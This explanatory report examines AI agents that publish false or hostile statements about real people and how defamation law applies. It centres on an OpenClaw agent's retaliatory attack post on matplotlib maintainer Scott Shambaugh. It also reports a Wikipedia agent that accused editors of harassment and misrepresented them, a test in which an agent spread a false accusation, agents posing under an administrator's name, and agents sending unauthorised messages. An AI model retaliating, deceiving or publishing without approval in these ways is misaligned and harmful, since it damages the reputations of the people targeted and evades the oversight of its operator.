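# False statements about real people by AI agents, and the limits of defamation law and platform moderation

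## What agent-originated falsehoods are and what is meant to stop them

An agent-originated falsehood is a false statement about a real person that an AI agent wrote and posted without a human's approval. HIIG's *The bot that bit back* (2026), an essay from a German internet research institute, recounts the case that made the problem widely known. In February 2026, an agent published a personal attack on Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer who maintains a widely used software library, after he rejected its code. People already have some protection against false statements about them, mainly through defamation law, platforms' moderation rules, and fact-checking, all of which were developed with human authors in mind. It is an open question how well these protections work when the author is a program and its owner has not read the text.

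### The parts of an agent

A language model is a program that has learned from a very large body of text to predict which words come next. On its own, it only produces text. An AI agent is a language model connected to tools, memory and a schedule so that it can take actions, such as posting online, without someone asking each time.

Suppose a woman wants a website about the builders in her town. She installs OpenClaw, a free program for running agents, and connects it to a language model that a large AI company sells access to. She opens an account for the agent on a blogging service and instructs it to publish a profile of one builder every night. On the ninth night, the agent searches the web for a builder, confuses him with a man of the same name in another state, and falsely posts that he has a criminal conviction. The woman is asleep at the time and may never read the post.

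She is the operator, the person or organisation that sets an agent up, gives it accounts and instructions, and can switch it off. The AI company is the model provider, since its model produced the sentences. OpenClaw is the agent framework, the software that connects the model to everything else. *Security, Privacy, and Ethical Risks in OpenClaw* (2026) says its parts include a gateway that runs on the operator's own machine, a layer of tools, add-on skills, and sessions that persist from one task to the next. The blogging service is the host, the platform where the text appears. Large companies now sell such agents too. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document for one of its strongest models, has an appendix on "dots", which the company describes as always-on agents.

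### Chatbot answers, human publishers and agent posts

Most court cases about false AI statements concern chatbots, where one person types a question and reads the reply. The law firm Haynes Boone reviewed the American suits and found only a handful, most of them settled or still pending. One claimant sued Microsoft after Bing confused him with a convicted criminal with almost the same name. In *Walters v. OpenAI*, the only case with a thoroughly reasoned decision, a Georgia court ruled for OpenAI in May 2025. AI search summaries raise similar issues but can reach many more readers. A Minnesota solar company sued Google over a false summary that it says drove customers away, and anyone who searched for the company might have seen it.

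Sometimes a person publishes text that a model wrote. Haynes Boone imagines a sports reporter who asks a chatbot about a football player and prints the answer unchecked, although the misconduct it describes was committed by another player with the same name. *Reputation Management in the ChatGPT Era* (Binns and Edwards, 2024) describes a real, milder case in which a website printed an apparently machine-written quotation that Reuben Binns, an Oxford professor, had never given, and placed him at the wrong university. Whoever ran that site chose to publish the text, so a court would have an ordinary defendant.

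An agent's post doesn't answer a user's question, and nobody reads it before the public does. This limits how far the reasoning in the chatbot cases applies. The claim in *Walters* failed partly because the only reader had seen OpenAI's warnings about errors and did not believe what he read. People who come across a blog post have not accepted any terms of use and may not know that a machine wrote it.

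An operator can require an agent to get approval before it sends or publishes anything. OpenAI gives its deployed agents a confirmation policy, a set of instructions on when to stop and ask the user, for instance before sending certain messages. In workplace tests that OpenAI made deliberately difficult, GPT-6 Astra sent unauthorised outside communications in 1.7% of cases without the policy and 1.4% with it. The older GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 12.9% of cases without it and 8.4% with it. Astra's rates are much lower, but they cover only messages the user did not want sent, so they don't apply to cases like that of the woman with the website, who told her agent to post.

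### Why models invent facts about people, and how often

A hallucination is a false statement that a language model produces as if it were fact. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), Kalai, Nachum and colleagues asked a leading open model to give Kalai's date of birth only if known. In three attempts, it produced three different wrong dates.

Their explanation is statistical. A model can learn spelling because spelling has patterns, but a name doesn't predict a birthday, and the 364 wrong dates look as plausible as the right one. They prove that the rate at which a model produces errors is at least roughly twice the rate at which the same model, used as a classifier, misjudges whether statements are valid. That second rate is high for facts without a pattern. So if 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear there exactly once, a model that has completed only its first stage of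 training should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong.

This is a problem for people who are only slightly known. *Where's the Liability in Harmful AI Speech?* (Henderson, Hashimoto and Lemley, 2023) contrasts Richard Nixon, about whom there is plenty of training text, with Lemley, a law professor. An early version of ChatGPT falsely reported that a court had found Lemley liable over trade secrets, a subject he has written academic articles about. The model had associated his name with the topic and generated the false details. Such reports often come with invented quotations and newspaper articles, which make them harder to recognise as false.

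Later training could teach a model to admit ignorance, but most of the tests that developers compete on give no credit for "I don't know", so a model scores higher by guessing. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a summary of the same research for general readers, compares two of its 2025 models on short factual questions. The model that declined to answer half the questions got 22% right and 26% wrong, while the one that almost never declined got 24% right and 75% wrong.

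Models can also make false statements when they have the relevant knowledge. Hu, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate*, wrote descriptions that fitted two similar scientists, added one fact that ruled out one of them, and asked eight model set-ups to choose. With web search off, the set-ups picked the wrong person in 2.5% to 37.2% of 2,925 questions, following the more famous association even though they often answered correctly when asked about the deciding fact alone. This looks much like the mix-up behind the Bing lawsuit. The wording of a request also matters. Jung and Gonen (2026), in *PhantomBench*, asked 23 models about things that do not exist and got confident descriptions at average rates as high as 86.7%, especially when the question assumed the thing existed. An instruction to write up somebody's "scandal" may well have the same effect.

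The newest general figures come from Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a test of factual knowledge in fields such as law, health and business, relaunched in October 2026. Its hallucination rate is the share of wrong answers among the questions a model did not get right, which also include partial answers and refusals. Google's Gemini 4 Argon has the lowest rate, at 4%. Claude Fable 5.1 has the highest share of correct answers, at 68%, but its net score of 46 (right answers minus wrong ones) implies that about 22% of its answers were wrong, a hallucination rate of roughly 70%. Developers' own figures need some care, since Fortune's *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics* (2026) reported that the hallucination rate in OpenAI's launch post for GPT-6 Astra changed from 4.2% to 2% within the day.

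Those figures aren't specific to people, and figures that are tend to be older. On PersonQA, OpenAI's internal test of questions about people, GPT-4.5 hallucinated 19% of the time in early 2025, according to Techzine. The smaller o4-mini hallucinated 48% of the time, according to Candid.Technology's *OpenAI report claims its latest models hallucinate more*. Another test, FActScore, breaks model-written biographies into single facts and checks each one. OpenAI used it in 2025 to test seven models without web access and found error rates between 3.7% and 37.7%. With web access, it measured 1.0% to 5.7% across five models.

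Agents can look things up, which clearly helps, but an agent that researches a person also makes many more claims. *Profiling for Pennies* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gave AI tools the names and employers of 30 consenting computer scientists and had people check every fact the tools returned. Among the commercial "deep research" products that did not refuse, between about 1% and 57% of the facts passed. The pass rate was 78% to 93% for a purpose-built agent, depending on the model it used, and 100% for human researchers. The best version of that agent collected about 96 facts per person, so about seven items in each profile failed the check. The models in the study date from 2024 and 2025, and current ones would probably do better. Still, a single false item of the wrong sort can ruin someone's career.

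### What a defamation claim requires

Defamation is the branch of law that deals with false statements that damage a reputation. In the United States a claimant generally has to show four things:

1. The defendant made a false statement of fact about the claimant, of a kind that harms reputation. Insults and pure opinion do not qualify.
2. The defendant published it, which in this field means communicating it to at least one person other than the one it is about, and had no legal privilege to do so.
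3. The defendant was at fault. A private person must show at least negligence, a failure to take the care that a reasonable person would have taken. A public figure must show actual malice, meaning that the defendant knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was.
4. The statement caused harm, or was so serious (a false accusation of crime, for example) that the law presumes harm.

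English libel law does not require the claimant to prove intention or carelessness. As Binns and Edwards explain, anyone who repeats a libel is in principle as responsible as its first author. German law relies largely on a general right of personality, which protects a person's public image. German courts have applied this right even to Google's automatic search suggestions.

Lawsuits are slow and expensive, so much of the everyday response to falsehoods has to come from other measures. Moderation is a host's enforcement of its own rules. The host removes or hides a post, or suspends the account, to stop a falsehood spreading. In Europe, the notice-and-action rule gives hosts a further reason to moderate, because a host that is told of unlawful content and does not act may become liable for it. American hosts have more freedom under Section 230, a 1996 statute that stops courts treating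 online services as the publisher of content that someone else supplied. Fact-checkers compare a claim with the evidence and publish what they find, which corrects the record but does not remove the claim. A provenance label is a mark or signed record showing that AI made a piece of content, or who made it. It does not show whether the content is true, but it can give readers a reason for doubt, and a label that can be traced to the maker gives the victim somebody to contact. An agent identifier, a credential that ties an agent's actions to a registered operator, would directly show the victim whom to contact.

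### The liability gap argument

A liability gap exists when a false statement harms a person and nobody can be made to answer for it. The case for thinking that agents open such a gap runs as follows:

1. A defamation claim needs a false statement of fact, and an agent's attack may consist mostly of opinion and insinuation.
2. It needs a legal person who published the statement, and an agent is not a legal person.
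3. In US law that person must be at fault, and an operator who never saw the post will deny it.
4. The law largely shields hosts from claims over what their users post.
5. Moderation and fact-checking miss the post.
6. The victim cannot trace the operator.

The person harmed then has nobody to sue and no dependable way to have the statement removed or corrected. This argument holds only if the model provider, which is not on the list, is also not liable, either because it did not publish the post or because it was not at fault.

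HIIG connects the argument to what philosophers call a responsibility gap: the more autonomous a system is, the harder it is to trace its output to a human being. The essay suggests that the law might do better to hold someone responsible for building or running the system than for the particular sentence. *No One to Blame* (2026) lists the parties behind OpenClaw, from framework developers and model providers to plugin authors, platforms and operators, and notes that the software's licence disclaims liability all along the chain. That last point is weaker than it looks, because a licence binds the people who accept it and the builder in the example never did. Legislation has not closed this gap either. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) notes that in February 2025 the European Commission announced it was withdrawing its proposed AI Liability Directive, which would have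 made it easier for victims to prove fault and causation.

The opposing view is that ordinary law already reaches the operator. Dickinson (2026), in *Law Proofing the Future*, argues that general rules on harm, fraud and contract have coped with new technologies since the printing press, and that statutes written for one technology tend to become outdated and favour large incumbents. On this view, the agent's lack of legal personality matters little because the law can look to the person using it. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* applies the same reasoning to contracts, where an order that an agent places binds whoever deployed it, provided the agent was that party's instrument and acted within its scope. Extending this to defamation would be a small step. A jury could find the woman with the website negligent because she opened the account, chose the subject and left the agent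 to write about named people, even though published error rates were available.

Such reasoning only works if the defendant can be identified, so victims need to be able to trace an agent's operator. Anonymity is an old problem in this field. Binns and Edwards considered suing the site that printed the false quotation but thought it a poor target, because its owners would be hard to identify, were quite likely abroad and might have no money. Agents make it much cheaper to be that kind of publisher. Chen and colleagues, for example, produced profiles for less than three dollars each.

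## The agent that attacked a software maintainer

The operator of the agent that attacked Scott Shambaugh eventually contacted him, but anonymously. Most of what the public knows about the case comes from the agent's blog, the operator's statement and four posts by Shambaugh, beginning with The Shamblog's *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (2026). These sources mostly agree about what the agent did, but it is much less certain whether a human told it to.

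### The rejected code and the agent's reply

Shambaugh helps maintain matplotlib, a library for drawing charts in the programming language Python that is downloaded about 130 million times a month. Anyone can propose a change, called a pull request, on GitHub, where the project keeps its code. A maintainer then either merges the pull request into the library or closes it. Coding agents had brought a surge of poor pull requests that strained the volunteers who reviewed them, so the project adopted a rule that any new code must involve a human who can show that they understand the change.

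In the second week of February 2026, a GitHub account named crabby-rathbun, which blogged as "MJ Rathbun", opened a pull request that replaced one way of combining arrays of numbers with a faster one in three files. The agent later reported that the operation took 13.18 microseconds instead of 20.63, a saving of 36%. Shambaugh had found this possible improvement, benchmarked it and written it up as a "good first issue", a small task that maintainers leave undone so that newcomers can learn on it. He explained in his second post that writing up the task had taken him longer than doing it would have. He closed the request with a note that the issue was for human contributors. The maintainers later dropped the idea because the gain was fragile and varied from machine to machine, so they would not have merged the code whoever wrote it.

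The agent published a log of what it did next as *Two Hours of War* (Rathbun, 2026). It looked up Shambaugh's GitHub profile and past contributions and found at least seven accepted speed improvements, including one of 25%. It then wrote a post accusing him of hypocrisy because the project had merged his 25% improvement but closed the agent's request, which offered 36%. It published the post on a blog that GitHub hosts and linked to it in a comment on the closed request. The first link was broken, so it deleted the comment and posted another. Willison (2026), a programmer with a widely read blog, reproduces the comment, which ends: "Judge the code, not the coder. Your prejudice is hurting matplotlib." By the agent's own account, this took about two hours from the time it submitted the code. It listed "Research is weaponizable" as a lesson and monitoring whether Shambaugh responded as a next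 step.

The post, titled *Gatekeeping in Open Source: The Scott Shambaugh Story*, was about 1,100 words long. In it, the agent claimed that the request had threatened Shambaugh, who feared that automation would make him worthless and was protecting "his little fiefdom". "It's insecurity, plain and simple," it wrote. It presented his closing of the request as personal prejudice, although he had applied the project's published policy. Shambaugh says the agent also searched the wider internet for personal information about him, used it to argue that he was "better than this", and presented hallucinated details as truth.

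The agent soon published an apology, *Matplotlib Truce and Lessons Learned* (copy kept by Longterm Wiki), dated the same day as the attack. It described its response as "personal and unfair" and gave the correct reason for the closure, which was that the project had reserved the issue for new human contributors. But the attack stayed online, and the agent kept sending code to other projects and blogging about it. In *Automated public shaming of open source maintainers*, Larson (2026) estimated from the agent's website that it had been running for no more than four days when it produced the attack.

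### How the operator had set it up

The agent ran on OpenClaw, which was very new. *From Agent-Only Social Networks to Autonomous Scientific Research* (2026) traces the software to a weekend project that Peter Steinberger, an Austrian developer, began in November 2025. It took the name OpenClaw on 30 January 2026, less than two weeks before the attack. On 28 January, another developer had launched Moltbook, a social network for AI agents only, and the operator connected MJ Rathbun to it early on.

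*Form Without Function* (2026), a study of Moltbook, describes OpenClaw's scheduler, the heartbeat, which by default runs through a checklist of recurring tasks every 30 minutes. The operator said, in a statement reproduced in Shambaugh's fourth post, that they had told the agent to create scheduled reminders of this kind for almost everything and to manage them itself. The reminders covered checking for mentions, finding projects, writing fixes, opening pull requests and answering comments. The operator also told the agent to set up a website and blog frequently, so that the operator could read the blog instead of getting messages. The agent was therefore set up from the start to publish without review, even if nobody planned an attack.

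The operator's messages were rarely longer than five to ten words. When the agent reported a comment on one of its pull requests, the operator usually answered with something like "you respond, dont ask me". After the agent reported the bad reactions to its matplotlib comment, the operator told it to "act more professional" and, by their account, did nothing else. They called the whole thing a social experiment to see whether an agent could contribute to scientific software.

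The agent had its own accounts and ran on an isolated virtual machine, a simulated computer inside a real one, which kept the operator's personal data from leaking. It also switched between models from several providers, so no single company could see everything it was doing. It is therefore unclear from the statement which provider's model wrote the attack.

This agent differed from others on the same software largely because of a text file called SOUL.md, the "soul document". A language model does not remember earlier sessions unless a program feeds them back to it, so OpenClaw has the agent read this file at the start of each session to give it a stable character. The operator's version opens with "You're not a chatbot. You're important. Your a scientific programming God!" It also includes the line "Don't let humans or AI bully or intimidate you", an instruction to champion free speech,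 and a rule against being "an asshole".

Shambaugh was struck by how ordinary the file was. Making a model misbehave usually takes a jailbreak, a contrived prompt that gets around its safety training, and he saw no sign of one. The file described a character in plain English and the model played it. Some readers on Hacker News, a discussion site for programmers, agreed that nothing in the file told the agent to attack anyone. Another reader took its first line as an order to pose as a human and called the file malicious. That reading seems strained, since the default OpenClaw file also includes the line "You're not a chatbot" and this agent openly presented itself as an AI.

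The agent could also rewrite the file. OpenClaw's default version includes the line "This file is yours to evolve", and the operator could not say when the lines about standing firm and free speech had appeared. They assumed the file had changed after the agent joined Moltbook. However, the file also instructs the agent to tell the user about any change, and the spelling mistakes in "Your a scientific programming God" and "1st ammendment" look like a person's. Shambaugh suspects that the operator wrote several of the combative lines and the agent added others. Who wrote these lines affects how far the operator could have foreseen the attack.

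### Who wrote the post

In his fourth post, Shambaugh set out three accounts of how the attack came about and gave his odds for each:

1. The agent wrote and published it without instruction, review or approval (75%).
2. The operator told the agent to write it, or saw it coming and approved (20%).
3. There was no agent, and a human wrote the post or prompted a chatbot for it by hand (5%).

False statements in the post would have originated with the agent only in the first case. If the operator ordered the attack, the agent was closer to a writing tool and the operator to an ordinary author.

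The best forensic evidence comes from the account's GitHub activity. Shambaugh plotted it using a method sent in by a reader, Robert Lehmann, and found that the account had acted at regular intervals, day and night, for 59 hours straight, from Tuesday evening to Friday morning. The attack came 8 hours into that period. The two posts, each about 1,000 words long, also followed the research too quickly for a person to have done the work by hand. They have the usual marks of machine prose, while the operator's statement is rambling and has spelling errors. The apostrophes are straight in the agent's posts and curly in the operator's statement, which suggests that the operator used a word processor.

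This is strong evidence against a human posing as an agent. It is much weaker evidence about whether the agent acted alone or on orders, because a person can type an instruction in a few seconds and leave the program to run for three nights. The operator could send messages throughout the 59 hours, and the only public logs are of the agent's activity on GitHub.

The case for an agent acting alone therefore rests on weaker signs. One is the operator's denial, although its sentence about not telling the agent what to say is missing the word "not", apparently by mistake. There was also little reason to expect the post to go viral, and the agent apologised and attacked nobody else, which would be odd if a troll were directing it. The agent commented that it was advised about getting on with maintainers only after the incident, but it also claimed to have deployed itself, and Shambaugh thought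 the comment too confused to rely on. He also takes the attack staying up after the apology as a sign that no operator was present. But the operator says they heard about the bad reactions and responded, so it seems more likely that they were present and left the post up.

From the first day, some people doubted that the agent had acted on its own. Willison thought an OpenClaw agent might well do this unprompted, but noted that a person could easily prompt one to do it while staying in full control. One Hacker News reader believed the operator had ordered the attack because they thought it was funny. Shambaugh had observed that ChatGPT and Claude refuse such a request on their own websites. A commenter on his blog replied that nobody would ask for a hit piece in those words, and that they would ask for an emotional argument against discrimination instead. Another commenter suspected that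 a person was role-playing through the agent, because the attack seemed so unlike its other posts.

Gizmodo's *It's Probably a Bit Much to Say This AI Agent Cyberbullied a Developer* noted that before the attack, the agent's blog had carried a post called "Today's Topic", a template with blanks for a lesson learned and an exciting discovery. To Gizmodo, this suggested that a careless person had told the agent to write excitable blog posts about everything it did. The operator confirmed telling the agent to blog frequently, which partly supports this reading. But telling an agent to blog is different from telling it to attack someone, so Gizmodo and Shambaugh could both be right.

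The operator's story remains unverified. They could post on the agent's blog, so they did control the agent, but Shambaugh acknowledges that they could have invented both their statement and the soul document. The agent's last post contains a matching copy of most of the document, but this is weak support because the operator could have uploaded it. Hacker News readers also doubted that this was a "social experiment", since the operator hadn't tracked changes to the agent's configuration. The operator waited six days to come forward and left the agent running in the meantime. Hacker News readers quoted their apology with some disgust because it began with "if".

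There are also possible motives for a hoax. Someone created a cryptocurrency named after the agent an hour or two after the story took off, although Shambaugh thinks it was more likely the work of opportunists with no link to the operator. He also cites an early estimate from Tsinghua University that humans posing as bots produced 54% of the activity on Moltbook. That makes it more plausible that a human was behind this post, but it isn't evidence about this particular account.

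Shambaugh's 75% estimate seems reasonable as a rough guide, though it is one person's judgement and he was the target. He thinks it matters little for most purposes whether the agent was told to attack him, because a tool that attacks people on command is about as worrying as one that does so unprompted, but it would matter a great deal in a defamation suit.

### Whether it was a "hit piece", and what it did

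One reader on Hacker News considered the label "hit piece" overblown, arguing that the agent had drawn a mistaken but understandable conclusion about why its code was rejected and had reported it sincerely, with some sharp criticism about discrimination. Another pointed out that free software has a long tradition of furious posts calling maintainers hypocrites and dictators. These objections have some merit, since the parts of the post that Shambaugh quotes are largely guesses about his motives and don't accuse him of a crime.

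Still, the agent's log is evidence against reading the post as a sincere report. The agent used the heading "Counterattack", called the post a "takedown", and listed creating a "permanent public record" as one of the results. A person who wrote that about a colleague would struggle to present the post as fair comment on a code review. The log shows that the post was an attack on Shambaugh's reputation as well as his decision, though it can't show what the language model meant, if it meant anything.

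Shambaugh estimated that about a quarter of the comments he saw online sided with the agent. These appeared mostly where people had linked directly to the agent's blog, and less often where readers had come through his own post or the full GitHub discussion. He thinks people sided with the agent because its post was well made and emotionally compelling, and nobody can check every claim they read.

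The estimate is an impression, not based on a count or sample, and people who comment are not typical of people who read. Someone may also side with the agent because they think good code should be welcome from any source, without believing that Shambaugh is insecure. Some of the commenters may not have been people. One comment under his second post came from a self-declared OpenClaw agent, which took his side. The figure shows that the agent's post persuaded or at least pleased a fair number of people, but not how many came to believe something false about him.

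There is also no evidence so far of concrete damage, such as a lost job. Shambaugh worried that an employer's AI tool might find the post and report that he was prejudiced, and Ars Technica soon published an article with quotations that an AI had invented and attributed to him. But he wrote that his effort to publish his own account first had worked "for now". He had unusual advantages. He already knew the author was an agent, so he did not have to fear a violent stalker. He had removed his personal details from data brokers, companies that collect and sell such information, and he had the time and skill to draft a detailed reply the same day. He expected "the next thousand people" would not be ready, and he called for rules that would make the people who run agents traceable.

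### Other agents that turned on named people

The closest parallel came a month later on Wikipedia. The Wikipedian's *TomWikiAssist* describes an agent running on OpenClaw and Anthropic's model Claude that began writing encyclopedia articles in the first week of March 2026. Volunteers recognised the prose as machine-written, and when they brought this up, the agent admitted it was an AI agent. One editor posted a string of characters that makes Claude stop responding, and another blocked the account. When the blocking editor later asked what the agent had been for, it gave a long answer that included, unprompted, the full name of its alleged operator.

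An editor used the stop string again, but this time it had no effect. The agent then wrote what amounted to a formal complaint on its own talk page, the discussion page attached to its account, accusing the editor of using a slur for robots and of harassment through the stop string. After losing access to that page too, the agent published a blog post called "The Interrogation", in which it accepted the block as fair but portrayed the editors as hostile and left out its complaint against one of them. 404 Media's *An AI Agent Was Banned From Creating Wikipedia Articles* quotes the agent as complaining that editors had questioned whether it "was real enough" to have chosen its own topics.

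This case is fairly well documented. Wikipedia keeps a public history of every edit, several outlets covered the story, and the operator, an executive at a financial technology firm, spoke to 404 Media. According to Gizmodo's *AI Agent Runs the I'm Being Censored Playbook*, he called the ban an "overreaction". The case is a weaker example of a falsehood than Shambaugh's because editors had used the stop string, and much of the complaint concerned whether that counted as harassment. The agent was also less independent than it first appeared, because the accused editor found signs in its public code that the operator had changed it between the two uses of the string.

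A laboratory case comes closer to defamation in the ordinary sense. In one test in *Agents of Chaos* (2026), a researcher impersonated an agent's owner, described a made-up emergency that included a false and serious accusation against a named person, and told the agent to spread the word as widely as possible. The agent emailed its full mailing list and other people as well. It also tried to post on Moltbook but couldn't, because its account had been suspended for an unrelated reason. A human, not the agent, invented the accusation, but the test shows that an agent may pass on a serious claim about someone without checking the claim or the identity of the person making it.

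Other incidents from 2026 involve deception without an attack on anyone's character. Moody (2026), in *AI Agents Are Not Going "Rogue"*, describes OpenAI agents that took over an old German-language wiki to coordinate their work. Some of their edits appeared under what looked like an administrator's username, with one letter swapped for an almost identical Cyrillic one. Readers could have believed that the administrator made these edits, which would be a false impression about a real person but hardly a smear. During security tests by the UK's AI Security Institute, agents created fake human identities and used them to try to manipulate people.

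The Shambaugh case has little formal documentation. The AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of harms involving AI, lists it as incident 1373, with "allegedly" in the title and six reports attached. At least one of those reports is a copy of Shambaugh's own blog post, so the entry adds little independent confirmation. On 14 November 2026, nine months after the attack, Matias, a researcher who studies online communities, asked on social media whether anyone was collecting examples of agents used for harassment (Matias, 2026). He linked to Shambaugh's case as his example.

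Unprompted attacks by agents on named people are rare among documented incidents, with one probable case, one similar but milder case and one staged experiment. Nobody can calculate a rate from these cases. Moltbook claimed 1.5 million registered agents within three days of its launch, but that figure doesn't show how many of them write about real people in public. In March, Wikipedia editors caught a second suspected agent, which ignored their warnings but stopped when they blocked it, and this may be the more common outcome.

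The known cases were the easiest to notice. Both agents disclosed that they were agents, and both encountered technical communities that keep public logs and know what OpenClaw is. A builder falsely described as a convicted criminal on a local website would have no such clues, and would probably blame a careless or malicious person. Attacks ordered by a human are even harder to count. One commenter on Shambaugh's blog said she deleted a social media page after a stalker used some 300 bots and her personal information to target her. Her account is unverified, and the attack would not have appeared in any database.

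## When a machine-written sentence counts as a false statement of fact

A defamation claim over the post attacking Scott Shambaugh would have to rest on particular false statements of fact. Those would be hard to identify because most of what he quotes from the post is guesswork about his motives. American courts have no settled rules specific to machine-written text, so they would probably judge the post much as they judge newspaper columns and blogs.

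### How courts separate fact from opinion

The leading American case, *Milkovich v. Lorain Journal* (1990), began with a brawl at a high school wrestling match in Ohio. The coach, Michael Milkovich, testified about it at two hearings, and a local sports columnist wrote that he had lied under oath. The Ohio courts dismissed Milkovich's claim because they considered the column constitutionally protected opinion. The U.S. Supreme Court disagreed and held that opinion has no separate privilege, but that a statement on a matter of public concern must be provable as false before a media defendant can be liable for it. The columnist's accusation met this test because a jury could compare Milkovich's testimony at the two hearings.

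The words count only if a reasonable reader would also take them as describing actual facts. Annenberg Classroom's *Court Decides Opinion Not Always Protected* quotes the Court's phrase for what remains protected, "loose, figurative or hyperbolic language", such as calling a strict landlord a dictator. Adding "I think" makes little difference, because "I think he lied under oath" still tells readers that he probably did. The decision alarmed lawyers who defend the press, although Counts and Argentieri, in *Demystifying the Law on Opinion and Embracing Milkovich*, consider that alarm unwarranted.

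Suppose the agent that profiles builders writes that a man charged $9,000 for a porch he built in two days, and calls this robbery. Readers can judge the insult against the facts given, so "robbery" is opinion on disclosed facts. The builder has a claim only if the price or the time is wrong. Now suppose the agent writes that nobody who had seen its research would let him into their home. Readers will assume that the agent found something terrible it hasn't disclosed, so the builder may have a claim if the implied facts are false or don't exist.

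Disclosing the facts behind an opinion is not a complete defence. The U.S. Supreme Court said in *Milkovich* that the opinion may still imply something false if those facts are wrong or incomplete. An agent could easily run into this problem by hallucinating a fact, stating it openly and basing a reasonable-sounding opinion on it.

### What the attack on Shambaugh asserted

The Shamblog reproduces enough of the post to try these rules on its wording.

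| Words from the post | Kind of statement | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| "He hid comments from other bots on the issue" | Checkable fact | The project's maintainers could confirm or refute it |
| "AI agents aren't welcome contributors" | Mostly checkable fact | It reports what Shambaugh decided, and he did reserve this task for humans |
| "gatekeepers like Scott Shambaugh" | Opinion on disclosed facts | The agent described the closed request and the code of his that the project had accepted |
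| "It threatened him" | Claim about motive | It is a guess about what he felt |
| "It's insecurity, plain and simple" | Claim about motive | It is a guess about why he acted |

The checkable statements are the least harmful. Even if the agent was wrong that Shambaugh hid comments, few people would think worse of a maintainer for doing so. The more harmful statements are the agent's guesses about his motives, which it introduced with "Here's what I think actually happened". A claim about someone's state of mind can be a statement of fact, as it was in *Milkovich*, where a columnist accused a coach of knowingly lying. But American courts usually treat a guess about motive as opinion when readers can see the facts behind it, and here readers could look up the whole exchange on GitHub.

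Shambaugh's best argument would probably concern the agent's suggestion that he decided who could contribute "based on prejudice". A reader who did not know that he was applying the project's own policy might think he had made up the rule, which is provably false. The operator's lawyer would answer that the post was plainly one side of an argument about AI in open-source software, and that reserving a beginner's task for humans is not the kind of prejudice that ruins a reputation. The operator would probably win on this point.

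The hallucinated details that Shambaugh complains of would be statements of fact, but to be defamatory, each would have to damage his reputation as well as be false. A statement can be false without being damaging, as with one of the invented quotations in Ars Technica, which The Shamblog reproduces. It is a sensible remark about how agents can research people and publish stories about them at scale. Shambaugh never said it, but it wouldn't make a reader think less of him.

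So one suggestion in the post, and perhaps some of the hallucinated details, could support a claim, but most of the hurtful parts could not. The builder with the invented criminal conviction has a much stronger claim, because the statement is obviously damaging and court records can prove it false. A hostile post can still make someone lose sleep, time and goodwill without being defamatory. Its target must then rely on other protections, such as platforms' rules against harassment.

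### *Walters v. OpenAI*

The fullest American ruling on whether a language model's output states facts came from a Georgia trial court in May 2025. Mark Walters hosts two nationally syndicated radio shows about gun rights. On 3 May 2023, his friend Frederick Riehl, who edits a gun news site, wanted a summary of a lawsuit that the Second Amendment Foundation, a gun rights group, had just filed against Washington State's attorney general. Riehl sat on the group's board and already had its press release and a copy of the complaint, the document that sets out the claims. OpenAI's *Memorandum of Law in Support of Motion for Summary Judgment* (2024) uses the chat logs to reconstruct what happened:

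1. Riehl pasted in passages from the complaint, and ChatGPT summarised them correctly.
2. He started a new session and pasted in only a web link to the complaint. ChatGPT replied, correctly, that it had no internet access and could not read the document.
3. He pasted in the link again. ChatGPT apologised, stated that it had now reviewed the document, and described a different lawsuit, about financial misconduct by an unnamed treasurer of the group.
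4. He asked once more whether it could read the link. ChatGPT answered yes and named Walters as the defendant.
5. He asked for the paragraph about Walters, and ChatGPT produced one.

All of this was false. Walters had never been the group's treasurer, nobody had accused him of misconduct, and the lawsuit did not exist. Riehl searched for news of it and found nothing, and the case number ChatGPT supplied belonged to an unrelated case. He phoned the head of the group, who told him the story was invented. He established this within about an hour and a half, according to ABA Journal's *ChatGPT creator isn't liable for embezzlement hallucinations that journalist didn't publish*, and he never published the accusation. The next day, he and Walters entered the same prompts and could not reproduce the error.

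Walters sued OpenAI a month later. Judge Tracie Cason eventually granted OpenAI summary judgment, a ruling made without a trial when there is no factual dispute for a jury to settle. Goldman's *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination* quotes her order at length. Cason rejected the claim on three grounds, each sufficient on its own.

Cason held that the output was not a statement of fact because a reasonable reader in Riehl's position would not have believed it without trying to verify it. Riehl had accepted terms of use that warned of incorrect output about real people, and a similar warning appeared below the text box throughout the session. He also knew from experience that ChatGPT could give answers he called "flat-out fictional". Quinn Emanuel's *Defamation in the AI Era*, a law firm's note to clients, adds that the order allows the reasonable reader "time for reflection".

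Cason found that OpenAI was not at fault. Walters argued that releasing a system known to make up statements about people was careless. Cason replied that this argument would make OpenAI liable for every error however much care it took, which is strict liability, not negligence. Walters had offered no evidence of what a careful company would have done differently, and he had not challenged OpenAI's expert, who testified that the company's efforts to reduce errors led the industry. Cason also found that Walters was a public figure and that OpenAI had not acted with actual malice.

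Walters could not recover damages. He conceded that he had suffered no actual loss, and he had told friends that the case was bringing him huge media attention. He could not get punitive damages either, partly because Georgia law required him to ask for a correction before suing and he had not done so.

The first ground is less secure than the other two. *Plaintiff's Brief in Opposition to Defendant's Motion for Summary Judgment* (Walters, 2025) cites testimony in which Riehl called the output "very convincing" and said he had begun to suspect his friend. Riehl's business partner also thought the accusation could be true. Riehl's testimony is hard to reconcile with the finding that he did not believe the output, though one can suspect something without believing it. OpenAI's lawyers conceded that Riehl might have suspected at one point that ChatGPT had found a different, non-public lawsuit,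 but argued that no reasonable user would have thought so.

According to Knowing Machines' *Walters v. OpenAI*, OpenAI had also argued more broadly that its outputs are "probabilistic" and so can never really count as fact. That argument is weak because how a sentence was produced does not determine what readers understand by it. A newspaper could not defend a false report by explaining that its reporter had guessed. The passages of the order that Goldman quotes rely instead on the warnings and on what this particular reader knew.

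Goldman thinks the case was so poor that it offers only limited guidance. The ruling also came from a trial court, so it is not binding on other courts. 報新聞's *AI說你犯罪怎麼辦* (2026), a Taiwanese survey of five AI defamation disputes, found no report of an appeal by mid-November 2026. Claims Journal's *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit* (2026) reported that in July 2026 a Delaware judge let an activist's defamation suit against Google over its AI models go ahead.

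### Warnings, and readers who never see one

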